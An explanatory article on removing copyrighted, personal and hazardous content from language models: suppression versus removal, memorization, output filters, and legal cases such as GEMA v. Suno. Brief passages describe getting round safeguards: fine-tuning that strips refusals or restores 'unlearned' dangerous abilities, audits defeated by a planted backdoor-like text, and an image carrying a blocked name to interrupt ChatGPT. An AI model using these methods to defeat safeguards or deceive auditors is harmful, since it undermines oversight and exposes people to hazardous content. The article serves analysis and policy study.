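# Removing content from AI models for legal reasons, and what it shows about the robustness of unlearning

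## What it means to remove content from a trained model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text by training on enormous text collections. These include copyrighted novels, private people's phone numbers, and scientific papers that could help someone make a weapon. Developers are under pressure to remove books and personal details from their models because of copyright and data-protection law, and to remove hazardous knowledge because of concern about misuse. Hazardous knowledge is knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm, chiefly in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. Much of the research on how to remove such content is called machine unlearning, a loose term for any method that alters a trained model to remove chosen content. Researchers disagree about how much these methods remove and how much they only hide.

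Suppose three people write to the same developer. A novelist wants the company's model to stop reciting her book. A private individual wants his phone number out of it. A biosecurity official wants the model to be unable to help anyone build a dangerous virus. All three are asking the developer to "remove" something, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removal from suppression. Removal means changing or rebuilding the model so that its weights, the numbers that determine what it produces, no longer carry the influence of the content. Suppression means making the content less likely to appear in the model's outputs, though it may remain in the weights. Suppression usually requires far fewer resources because of how training works.

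### How training turns text into weights

Each weight sets how strongly one node in a large network influences another. In training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on enough fairy tales, which will likely give "time" the highest probability after "once upon a". That preference comes from many weights acting together, not from a line in the model that reads "once upon a time", and the same weights also affect what the model writes in a contract or a recipe.

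An engineer can delete a customer's row from a database without affecting the other rows, but, as Bogen and colleagues stress, nobody can cleanly find and remove a single training example from a model's weights. *Guess or Recall?* (2025), a study of where models store memorized text, describes a memorized paragraph as spread over many triggers that are entangled with the model's general language ability. Removing the paragraph may therefore damage other abilities too.

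Memorized text may be spread unevenly through a model, however. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, traced how the Pythia models, a family of small research models with public training data, come to recite certain passages. This learning occurred throughout the network but was strongest in the lower layers, those nearest the input. The researchers then set well under one in a thousand of the weights in a one-billion-parameter model to zero. The model stopped reciting the passages in their sample, and its error on other text rose only modestly.

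This is the best evidence here for something like surgical deletion, but it has limits. The sample had 64 memorized passages per model, and the largest model in the zeroing test had 2.8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. To find the right weights, the researchers needed the exact passages and copies of the model saved during training. They judged success by whether the model, given the first 32 tokens of a passage, would continue with the next 32, which tests only one way of extracting the text. Eichin and colleagues say the effects on robustness and on other predictions are unclear.

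### Memorization and extraction

A model memorizes a piece of training data when it stores the data in its weights in a form from which someone could reproduce it. Extraction is prompting the model to output memorized data word for word or nearly so. Memorization happens during training, so a model can contain memorized data that nobody has ever extracted.

One short passage shows why the difference matters. Near the end of *The Great Gatsby* comes a sentence that begins "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy". Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave the start of the quotation to the LLaMA 1 models, which Meta released in 2023, and computed the chance that each would continue it exactly. That chance is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each successive token:

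$$p = \prod_{t} \Pr(\text{token}_t \mid \text{all earlier tokens})$$

Products of this kind shrink fast. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would complete a 50-token passage only about 0.5% of the time. For the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA 1 model, the figure for the *Gatsby* quotation was 35.2%, or roughly one prompt in three. Luck does not produce numbers like that. Cooper and colleagues set their threshold for extraction at 0.1%, and all the LLaMA 1 models cleared it on this quotation, so all of them had memorized it, though some gave it up much more readily than others. (Most models in the study had not memorized most of the books.)

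A tester who can only send prompts and read answers could miss the quotation even though it is still in the weights. Three attempts would produce no exact copy about 27% of the time. For a passage right at the 0.1% threshold, even a thousand attempts would produce none more than a third of the time. The researchers avoided this problem by reading the token probabilities directly from the model, which a chat window does not allow.

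### Four places where a developer can act

The developer in the example can change the training data, the weights after training, the model's trained refusals, or the software around the model.

Training a new model on the data without the novel is the only method that plainly counts as removal, because the book never enters the training and so cannot shape the weights. Researchers call this retraining from scratch and judge other methods against it. It also discards the computing used to train the old model, and Bogen and colleagues describe the cost as often prohibitive. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which reviews more than 180 papers, describes a variant that takes less computing. The developer splits the data into portions, saves copies of the model during training, and after a request retrains from a copy that the unwanted portion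 never affected. This works only if the developer planned for it before training.

Choosing training data carefully does not guarantee that a model won't produce unwanted content, either. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can still draw something close to Mickey Mouse because those pictures include personal photographs from places such as Disney World. Similarly, a model retrained without the man's phone number might still produce it from what it has learned about phone numbers generally. The official's request is even harder to meet. Bogen and colleagues observe that formulas for toxic molecules can follow from a high-school chemistry curriculum, and leaving out all of high-school chemistry would remove far more than the official intended.

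Most unlearning research works on the weights of a finished model instead. The simplest method runs training in reverse on the unwanted text to make its words less probable. Other methods disrupt the model's internal activity when the topic comes up, or train the model to give a substitute answer. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) sort these methods into suppression, obfuscation and editing in *Position*, a paper on the overuse of the word "unlearning". They argue that none of the methods guarantees the model that retraining would have produced. Bogen and colleagues also classify most of them as suppression. Anyone who claims that such a method removes content therefore needs experimental evidence.

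The developer must also decide what material to give the unlearning method. The novelist can hand over her book, but she does not know which quotations and near-copies elsewhere in the training data help the model reproduce it. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and Khatua, 2026) compares ways of gathering that material for songs and books. Searching by matching words or exact strings often suppressed the requested passages only weakly. Selecting material with knowledge of the final test suppressed them almost completely but also damaged other content.

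Trained refusals, a form of suppression, are what a chatbot user is most likely to notice. The developer fine-tunes the finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, in this case examples in which a request for a chapter or a virus protocol is politely refused. Fine-tuning alters the weights, but these examples teach the model when to decline and don't target the stored text.

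An output filter is software outside the model that checks each response and blocks any containing the unwanted content before the user sees it. The model's weights don't change, so a filter can only suppress content, not remove it. Another drawback is that the filter must be able to recognize what it blocks, as Bogen and colleagues illustrate with a filter for pictures of Spiderman. To block the man's phone number, the company may have to keep a copy of the number he wanted removed.

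### Levels of access

Whether suppression is good enough depends largely on what people can do with the model. A filter might do everything the novelist cares about, as long as everyone reaches the model through the company's own website. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access for outside evaluators, which can also describe attackers' access.

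With black-box access, a person can send prompts and read the answers, as any chatbot user does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this typical of most current third-party evaluations. Grey-box access also lets the person see some of the model's workings or fine-tune it on their own data. Ordinary customers can sometimes buy fine-tuning as a service. They upload examples, the company runs the training on its own machines, and they use the altered model without holding the weights. Charnock and colleagues give the older GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud as an example. White-box access means full access to the model's internals. Anyone can get it for an open-weight model by downloading the weights, which they can then run and retrain.

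Suppose the developer answers the official's request with a filter and trained refusals. A chat user faces both, though clever phrasing sometimes gets past them once someone has found it. A customer of a fine-tuning service can remove the refusals by training the model on examples of compliance, but the company still runs the filter, which may catch the answer. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), refusals can weaken even when the new training data looks harmless, and fine-tuning can restore dangerous abilities that developers had "unlearned". The paper treats changes to the weights as a threat only to open-weight models, which seems too narrow because companies also sell fine-tuning for closed models.

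Once the weights are public, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter, which is separate from the model. They can also remove the refusals with further training. The developer then relies entirely on the changes unlearning made to the weights to keep the content from people who can experiment for as long as they like without being monitored.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes increasingly strong levels of removal. At the lowest level, the model no longer gives the content under ordinary prompting, and the protection holds against black-box users in standard conditions. At a higher level, the method has weakened the content in the model's internal representations, but an attacker may still recover part of it. At the highest level, even an attacker who has the model's weights cannot recover the content. The survey calls this an open challenge for large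 language models.

Even when a developer has truly removed a paper from a model, a user who has a copy can paste it into the prompt. Bogen and colleagues note that the model can then reason about the material much as if the developer had never removed it.

### What a test can show

If a model recites a long, distinctive passage that neither the user nor a web search supplied, the passage must be in its weights. Output tests can therefore prove that content is present, but they cannot prove that it is absent. Charnock and colleagues point out that sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast space of possible inputs, and Yoon and colleagues cite cases in which a paraphrase or a little fine-tuning brought "forgotten" material back. Yet *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) finds that the most widely applicable checks still rely mainly on outputs, and *Auditable Unlearning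 for LLMs* (2026) concludes that standard evaluations give the person who requested deletion no direct, verifiable evidence of it. Fine-tuning tests can reveal content that output tests miss. If a text returns word for word after training on material that does not contain it, the weights already held it; if it does not return, the tester knows only that this amount of fine-tuning was not enough to recover it. Inspecting the model's internals can detect traces that never appear in its answers, which is why *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) ranks such inspection above behavioural checks. Audits can also be deliberately defeated. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) assumed that a dishonest party controlled the training, and built a case in which standard audits passed a model as clean even though a single prompt recovered a planted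 text in full. The most direct evidence of absence comes from knowing what was in the training data or from comparing the model with one trained without the content, though even then the model may be able to infer some of what its developer left out.

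## What legal demands have led developers to do

Legal demands have so far led developers of language models to add filters, offer erasure forms, pay money and delete training files. No publicly known order or settlement has made a developer run an unlearning method on a language model and then show that the content was gone. A July 2026 German judgment against Suno, whose AI model generates songs, comes closest, but it was not final when issued.

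### Erasing personal data

Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right to have a company erase their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when the company no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully. There are exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. The article is fairly easy to apply to a customer database, but it doesn't specify whether a company with a language model must change the weights or can simply stop the model from outputting the data.

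For search engines, EU law already accepts something short of deletion. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), a dispute between Google and the French data-protection authority, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered requests to hide links that appear in searches for a person's name. It held that when Google grants such a request, it must hide the links on all its EU versions and discourage European users from getting around this, but need not hide them worldwide. The page behind the link stays online, and searches for other words can still find it. The ruling is a weaker precedent for output filters than a developer might claim, because Google did not write or host the page, whereas the developer built the model that may contain the data.

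Regulators have disagreed about whether a model contains personal data in the first place. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that a large language model does not store any, so that a person's rights could apply to the chatbot's inputs and outputs but not to the model. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different line in its Opinion 28/2024. On the Board's view, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

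- that someone could extract the data of people in the training set directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data by querying it, deliberately or not.

Authorities must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model's legal status therefore depends on the kind of measurement that extraction researchers make, but the Board set no numerical threshold. In their work on books, Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if the model would produce it once in a thousand tries. Each national authority has to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a phone number is negligible. The Board also noted that an authority could order a developer to erase unlawfully processed data or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the model itself.

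California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, states that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. This brings such systems under the state's consumer privacy law, which includes a right to deletion. But that right covers information that a business collected from the consumer, and the law excludes much publicly available information, so a person whose phone number a developer scraped from a public web page may get little help from it. AB 1008 also doesn't specify how a company should delete information from a model's weights.

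Italy's data-protection authority temporarily halted ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. Before the service resumed, OpenAI gave people a way to request erasure of inaccurate information, but told the authority that it was technically unable to correct the inaccuracies. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block answers about the person only by blocking all information about them.

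A second noyb complaint, filed in March 2025, concerned a Norwegian man. ChatGPT had told him that he had murdered two of his children, mixing this false claim with true details about his life. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story once it could search the web, but noyb objected that the false claim might still be in the model. The case is difficult for unlearning as well as for filters. As far as anyone knows, nobody had ever written the story down, so there was no training document to remove.

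### The blocked names

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer" and stopped with an error message instead. OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and soon lifted the block. Users found several more names with the same effect, including those of an Australian mayor and an American law professor. ChatGPT had earlier made false claims of serious wrongdoing about both men. OpenAI did not explain how each name came to be blocked, so the link to particular legal complaints is an inference, though a fairly safe one for these two men.

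Ars Technica reported in December 2024 that the names caused no error in OpenAI's developer interface, which is good evidence that the block was part of the ChatGPT product and that the weights could still produce the names. The block also affected everyone else with those names. Outsiders could use it to interrupt ChatGPT, as one user showed by putting a blocked name in faint print inside an image.

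### Orders to delete whole models

The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to destroy entire models. Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had misled its users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos, and confirm this in a sworn statement. The Commission reached similar settlements in 2022 with the company behind a weight-loss app for children, and in 2023 with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in its shops.

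These orders do remove the content, because they require deleting the whole model, and nobody has to find one person's photos among the weights. But the models involved were small and specialised. Deleting a general chatbot because of one man's phone number would be hard to justify as proportionate, which may be why no regulator has ordered it.

### How a recitation filter works

The name block was about as simple as a filter can be, since it only had to stop ChatGPT from writing one short string of letters. A recitation filter has to stop the model from reciting a chapter while still allowing ordinary phrases. The standard design has four steps.

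1. The company splits each protected text into short overlapping runs of words, say eight words each. A novel of 100,000 words gives 99,993 runs.
2. It converts each run into a hash, a number that serves as the run's fingerprint, and stores the hashes in an index.
3. While the model writes, the filter hashes the latest eight words and looks the result up.
4. If several runs in a row match, the filter cuts the answer off.

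Google runs a similar check on its Gemini models, though it does not publish a full account of the method. Its developer documentation lists "recitation" as one reason a response may stop early, and explains that the output may resemble certain existing data. Google advises developers who run into this to make their prompt more distinctive and raise the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. Both changes push the model towards different wording but leave its weights unchanged.

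A developer that promises to block a book has to keep the book, or at least its fingerprints. If the developer erased the book everywhere, including from the filter's index, the filter could no longer distinguish it from other prose.

Fingerprints can be compact. One common structure, a Bloom filter, needs only about ten bits per run, so the whole novel would take up about 125 kilobytes, and nobody could read the story from it. The price is an occasional false match. With $b$ bits per stored run and $k$ different hash functions, the chance that an innocent run matches is roughly

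$$\left(1 - e^{-k/b}\right)^k$$

With ten bits per entry and seven hash functions, the false-match rate is about 0.8%. A 500-word answer contains 493 eight-word runs and would produce about four false matches, so the filter should act only after several matches in a row.

Fingerprints protect personal data much less. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer can hash them all and find which one matches a stored hash. A plain list of hashed phone numbers therefore reveals almost as much as a list of the numbers themselves.

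The other weakness is that small edits change the fingerprints. Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that blocked every exact copy of the training text (*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2022). Models still leaked memorized passages with slight changes, such as capital letters or doubled spaces. A company can make its matching more tolerant, but the filter then also blocks more legitimate text.

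### Guardrails in American copyright cases

Music publishers including Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023 because its chatbot Claude had reproduced song lyrics. In January 2025 the two sides agreed on part of the dispute. The *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order* (2025) commits Anthropic to keeping its existing "Guardrails", described as measures by which Anthropic "asserts that it seeks to prevent infringing outputs". This wording attributes the claim to Anthropic, and the publishers did not vouch for the measures. Anthropic must also apply them to future versions of Claude, and the court settles any dispute about them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Reaches Agreement With Music Publishers Over AI Copyright Dispute*. The publishers can report failures, which Anthropic must then investigate.

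The agreement covers Claude's outputs but leaves the dispute over training open, as Tech Policy Press' *What Anthropic's Deal With Music Publishers Does and Doesn't Do* points out. Judge Eumi Lee refused the publishers' request to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics in the meantime. She found the request overbroad and not necessary to prevent irreparable harm, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025).

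Guardrails can hurt a developer in court as well as help it. TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* reports that Anthropic said early in the case that it had always had guardrails, and that any lyrics that got past them were a "bug". The publishers then argued that Anthropic must have known its users asked for lyrics, because it had built guardrails to block them. Lee let the publishers' claims over users' infringement proceed partly on that basis. The ruling was only on whether those claims could proceed, so Complete Music Update's *Anthropic's own guardrails revive full copyright lawsuit from litigious music publishers* overstates it by saying the guardrails "prove" Anthropic knew.

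The publishers have asked Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs in training and in outputs, and they now say the company added copyright guardrails only after they sued. The parties argued the motion in October 2026, and Lee had not ruled by 24 October, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). In a separate suit over more than 20,000 songs, the judge dismissed the publishers' claims but allowed them to try again, as Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports.

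Two rulings from June 2025 favored developers on training, in cases where their models had not been shown to give users more than short fragments of the plaintiffs' books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books, and Alsup noted that Anthropic had placed software between the model and the user to prevent this. He did not extend fair use to the pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded and kept. Anthropic later settled over those for at least $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to change or retrain Claude. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, mainly because the authors had too little evidence of harm to their market. Meta's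 Llama models had been shown to produce only short fragments of their books.

One factor in fair use is how much of a work the defendant used, and AI developers normally use all of it. In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office thought this should count less against a developer whose model has effective limits on outputting protected material. The Office also thought that a model's weights could themselves be copies of a work the model has memorized. The report does not bind courts, but a developer's lawyer who reads it alongside *Bartz* will advise spending money on filters, because they help in court and cost a tiny fraction of what retraining does.

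### A news agency in Delhi

The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in 2024 and asked it, among other things, to delete ANI's material. OpenAI said that it had already put ANI's website on a blocklist for future training. As for data it already held, Reuters reported in January 2025 that OpenAI told the court it could not delete it, because it had to preserve training data for the lawsuits against it in the United States. (A legal duty to keep evidence can therefore work directly against a legal demand for deletion.)

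On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal refused ANI an interim injunction against OpenAI. He held that storing ANI's news stories for training was fair dealing under Indian law. He also found that ANI had not satisfied the court that any memorization or regurgitation had occurred (Srivastava, *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news*). ANI appealed, and by mid-September the court had asked OpenAI to reply (Business Standard, *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling*, 2026).

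On memorization, Bansal decided only that ANI had not made its case at an early stage of the suit, on the evidence it chose to bring. This does not establish that the articles are absent from ChatGPT's weights. With better prompts at a different time, the same model might or might not have produced the evidence ANI needed.

### Two courts that looked inside the model

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, has won twice in Munich. Its first win, in November 2025, was against OpenAI over song lyrics. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. The model reproduced them in response to very simple prompts asking for the text or refrain of a named song, and they were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. According to Conventus Law, the court concluded that the lyrics were fixed in the model and did not require GEMA to identify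 the particular weights that held them. It found infringement in both the model and the outputs and granted an injunction, according to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*. OpenAI appealed, and Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, expected the outcome to depend on whether memorization counts as reproduction. The appeal was still under way in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

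In the second case, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) went further and on 31 July 2026 ordered Suno to stop reproducing six songs, among them "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", "by storing parameters or other data structures" in its models in Germany. Each breach can cost Suno up to €250,000. The court also barred Suno from offering such a model in Germany and from copying the songs for training in the United States.

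GEMA's staff and lawyers gathered evidence by prompting the model with a song's lyrics, title and musical style, but no information about the melody, and comparing the music it generated with the original. They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", a German pop hit, 124 times for "Big in Japan", and between four and fourteen times for each of the other songs. GEMA says other attempts also produced infringing music and it picked the clearest example for each song. The court accepted that these outputs proved memorization. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court compared the model to an MP3 or JPEG file, which also discards detail and still counts as a copy.

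Suno had pointed to its own protective measures. GEMA answered that these had not existed when it sued, and that they only prevented regurgitation, not memorization in the model. This was GEMA's argument rather than a finding by the court, but the court's order is consistent with it, because a filter on Suno's website would not stop Suno from storing the songs in the model's parameters.

The order requires the result that unlearning is supposed to deliver, but leaves the method to Suno. Suno could retrain without the six songs, try an unlearning method, get GEMA's permission, or stop storing and offering the model in Germany. The order sets no test by which Suno could show that the songs were gone, and judging by the 176 prompts, such a test would be hard. If a model produced a recognisable "Atemlos" only once in 176 attempts on average, an inspector who tried 100 times would have a 57% chance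 of never hearing it.

The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator, Stable Diffusion, whose developer, Stability AI, had been sued by the photo agency Getty Images. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. In November 2025 the judge, Joanna Smith, held that an infringing copy could be intangible, but that the model's weights did not reproduce Getty's images, according to Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026*. She then allowed Getty to appeal. Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not contain an actual copy, as Tobitt (2025) reports. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK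 AI copyright questions*.

The Munich and London rulings, which people often present as contradictory, may differ partly because the courts were dealing with different models and different evidence. Models vary a great deal in what they memorize, and the Munich judges remarked that "not all models memorize their training data".

| Demand | What followed | Did the weights have to change? | Who checked, and how |
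|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints about false statements in ChatGPT, 2023–2025 | An erasure form; offers to block answers about a person | No | Complainants, by prompting |
| FTC order against Everalbum, 2021 | Deletion of face-recognition models | Yes, by destroying the models | The company, by sworn statement |
| *Concord v. Anthropic*, lyrics | Agreement to keep guardrails | No | The publishers, with disputes going to the court |
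| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, books | Payment; destruction of pirated files | No | No test of the model required |
| *ANI v. OpenAI*, news | Interim injunction refused; appeal | No | The court, on ANI's evidence |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI*, lyrics | Injunction; appeal | The court found infringement in the model | The court, from simple prompts |
| *GEMA v. Suno*, songs | Injunction, not final when issued | Yes, unless Suno gets permission or withdraws the model from Germany | The court, by comparing outputs with the songs |
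| *Getty v. Stability AI*, photographs | Claim about the model dismissed; appeal | No | The court, on the parties' technical evidence |

None of these proceedings is known to have tested a model before and after a removal. A settlement shows what the parties were willing to accept, and a publisher may sensibly accept a filter that a determined attacker could beat, because its market is ordinary users. The legal record is therefore poor evidence about unlearning methods, which courts have had few chances to examine.

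### Whether a memorized work is a copy

If a model's weights are a copy of a book, a filter cannot cure the infringement, and US law lets a court order infringing copies destroyed. In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times asked for the destruction of GPT models that incorporate its articles.

American courts have rejected the broad claim that a model infringes simply because its developer trained it on a work. They have not yet decided whether a model that has memorized a work contains a copy of it. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, try to predict how the courts will rule. Mark Lemley is a law professor at Stanford who has represented Anthropic, Meta and Stability AI in some of these cases but had no clients as of July 2026. A. Feder Cooper is a computer scientist who has measured how much of various books models can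 reproduce.

Lemley and Cooper note that a model's output usually depends partly on chance, so the same model may recite a page on one attempt and not on the next. The statute and earlier cases offer little guidance on an object that might or might not produce a work. They therefore expect courts to take a functional approach and to find a copy only where it is "straightforward to extract" the work in outputs. They call this result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law, but think it is the most likely outcome under current law.

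The opposing view is that stored text is a copy however hard it is to extract. The US Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed "by any method now known or later developed", and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. Cooper had earlier taken this view with James Grimmelmann in *The Files are in the Computer*, which argues that memorized text in a model's weights meets the definition. Similarly, an encrypted hard disk full of novels contains copies of them even if the person holding it doesn't know the password. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since the earlier paper is about what the definition covers and the later one is largely a forecast of how judges will apply it.

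On either view, one LLaMA 1 model has a copy of the passage from *The Great Gatsby*, because it would continue the quotation about one time in three. The views differ on a passage that a model would continue only once in a thousand attempts, which is still in the weights but which few people would call straightforward to extract. In the Munich cases, lyrics that a model returns when someone simply asks for them would pass Lemley and Cooper's test, but a song that takes 176 attempts might not. The Munich judges faced the same difficulty. They held that "Atemlos" was stored in Suno's model, but refused to find that Suno had made the song "available" under one provision of German law, because someone who may need 176 attempts cannot get the song when they choose, as PPC Land explains.

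What developers do will depend heavily on which view prevails. Under the functional view, a developer could stop its model from counting as a copy by making extraction difficult, which suppression can do. The dispute would then be over how difficult extraction must be, and for whom. Courts might treat a closed chatbot differently from an open-weight model with identical weights, because anyone can retrain the open-weight model. Under the storage view, developers would have to remove the content and would need a way to prove they had. In Europe, developers face some pressure to suppress infringing outputs under either view, because an adviser to the EU's top court has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing responses from Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

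### What music companies say about unlearning songs

According to the critic Chris Castle of the site MusicTechPolicy, some AI music companies have been telling musicians not to worry because the companies can always take their songs out later. Castle calls this promise practically fiction. *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) quotes a similar pitch but attributes it only to "AI developers", so it is hard to say how common the promise is or exactly what any one company offers.

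Castle distinguishes a contractual promise to leave a song out of future training, which a company can keep by deleting a file, from a promise to make an existing model forget the song. He warns musicians not to treat the first as proof of the second. Castle has an interest in the question, because musicians have a stronger case for payment and consent in advance if removal doesn't work. He has set up a public collection of research on the subject. Houghton tells musicians never to trade permission or payment in advance for a promise of later deletion, and calls consent before training the only real protection.

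Settlements in the music industry suggest that the larger companies don't rely on unlearning either. When Warner Music settled with Suno in November 2025, the companies announced that Suno would launch new models trained on licensed material and then retire its old ones.

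## Why removing a text and removing an ability are different problems

The Munich court ordered Suno to stop storing six songs in its models, but set no test for whether a song was gone. Researchers have several definitions of "gone", and a model can meet one while failing another. The choice of definition matters most when the target is an ability rather than a text. A text is a string of words, which a developer can at least search for in the training data. An ability, such as finding the fault in a failed chemical synthesis, may come from thousands of documents that nobody would object to individually. Researchers developed much of the theory of unlearning for individual people's records, largely because of the GDPR, and only later extended it to abilities.

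### Three yardsticks

The oldest yardstick is closeness to a model retrained from scratch without the forget set, the data that the developer wants to remove. No single retrained model can serve as the reference. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the documents in random order, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. The definition therefore compares probabilities. Write $D$ for the training data, $S$ for the forget set, $A$ for the training procedure and $U$ for the unlearning method. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give a standard version, in which two conditions must hold for every set $R$ of possible weights:

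$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]+\delta$$

$$\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]+\delta$$

An unlearned model must have any given property with nearly the same probability as a retrained model, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ set how much the two probabilities may differ. Suppose 2% of retrained models would complete a certain phone number correctly. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, at most about 2.2% of unlearned models may do so. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the limit is above 100%, so the guarantee doesn't restrict how many unlearned models can complete the phone number.

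Checking this on a large model would take many full retraining runs, which nobody can afford. Comparing answers to a list of prompts is cheaper, but *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that agreement on a finite list does not establish that the distributions match. Yoon and colleagues would accept a stand-in for a retrained model, such as a copy of the model saved before it saw the forget set, if researchers say plainly what it fails to capture.

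A different yardstick is whether the weights still carry any information about the target. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, illustrate it with the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. (It was 1948.) Imagine a second world in which the answer was 1949, and a model trained there. If unlearning has worked, nobody should be able to tell from the weights which world a model came from. With $Y$ for the answer and $\theta$ for the weights before unlearning, the condition is

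$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the two years are equally likely beforehand and an expert could always read the right one from the weights, $I$ is 1 bit. If the expert is right 90% of the time about either year, $I$ is at least 0.53 bits. If no one can do better than chance, $I$ is zero. The definition only makes sense for questions whose answers people can't work out from other things they know.

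The most lenient yardstick is cost. Deeb and Roger concede that full removal may be more than safety requires, because it could be enough to make the information hard to reach. A developer using this yardstick lists the attacks that matter and sets a pass mark. Xu and colleagues write the condition as

$$V_{p,a,h}\le \epsilon_p$$

where $V$ is the influence of the target that testers still find by route $p$, under attack $a$, at a time $h$ after the unlearning, and $\epsilon_p$ is the most the developer will accept. The weakness is the list, because an attack that nobody thought to include can succeed against a model that passed.

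The three yardsticks disagree even on simple cases:

| Model | Retraining | Information | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without a novel, while fan sites in the data still quote a passage from it | Passes | Fails for that passage | Fails if a simple prompt brings the passage out |
| The original model with trained refusals | Fails | Fails | Depends on the attacker |
| All weights replaced with random numbers | Fails | Passes | Passes |

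(The last model is useless, which is why any sensible test also measures what the model should have kept.)

Real papers disagree in the same way. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can bring it back while the weights stay the same. RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics, meets this criterion, although the paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested RMU by retraining the model and concluded that the method mostly hides knowledge. The two conclusions are compatible because they rest on different tests, but a reader who saw only the word "erasure" would not know that.

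### Which yardstick each demand needs

The right yardstick for a deletion request depends on what the person objects to. If he objects to a company using his data without consent, the retraining yardstick fits well, because it describes the model the company would have had without his data. Bogen and colleagues note that in this case it may not matter if the model can still infer things about him from data that other people agreed to share. If he objects to strangers getting his phone number, it fits better to measure how much effort it takes to extract the number from the model. The European Data Protection Board's opinion in effect uses this effort test.

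A model can also pass the retraining test, by matching a model trained without the disputed text, and still produce the output that led to the complaint. When ChatGPT falsely called a Norwegian man a murderer, there was apparently no training text to remove, so the original model already passes. Even where there is text to delete, Yoon and colleagues warn that a model without the true facts may invent plausible false ones, which could lead to a new complaint about accuracy.

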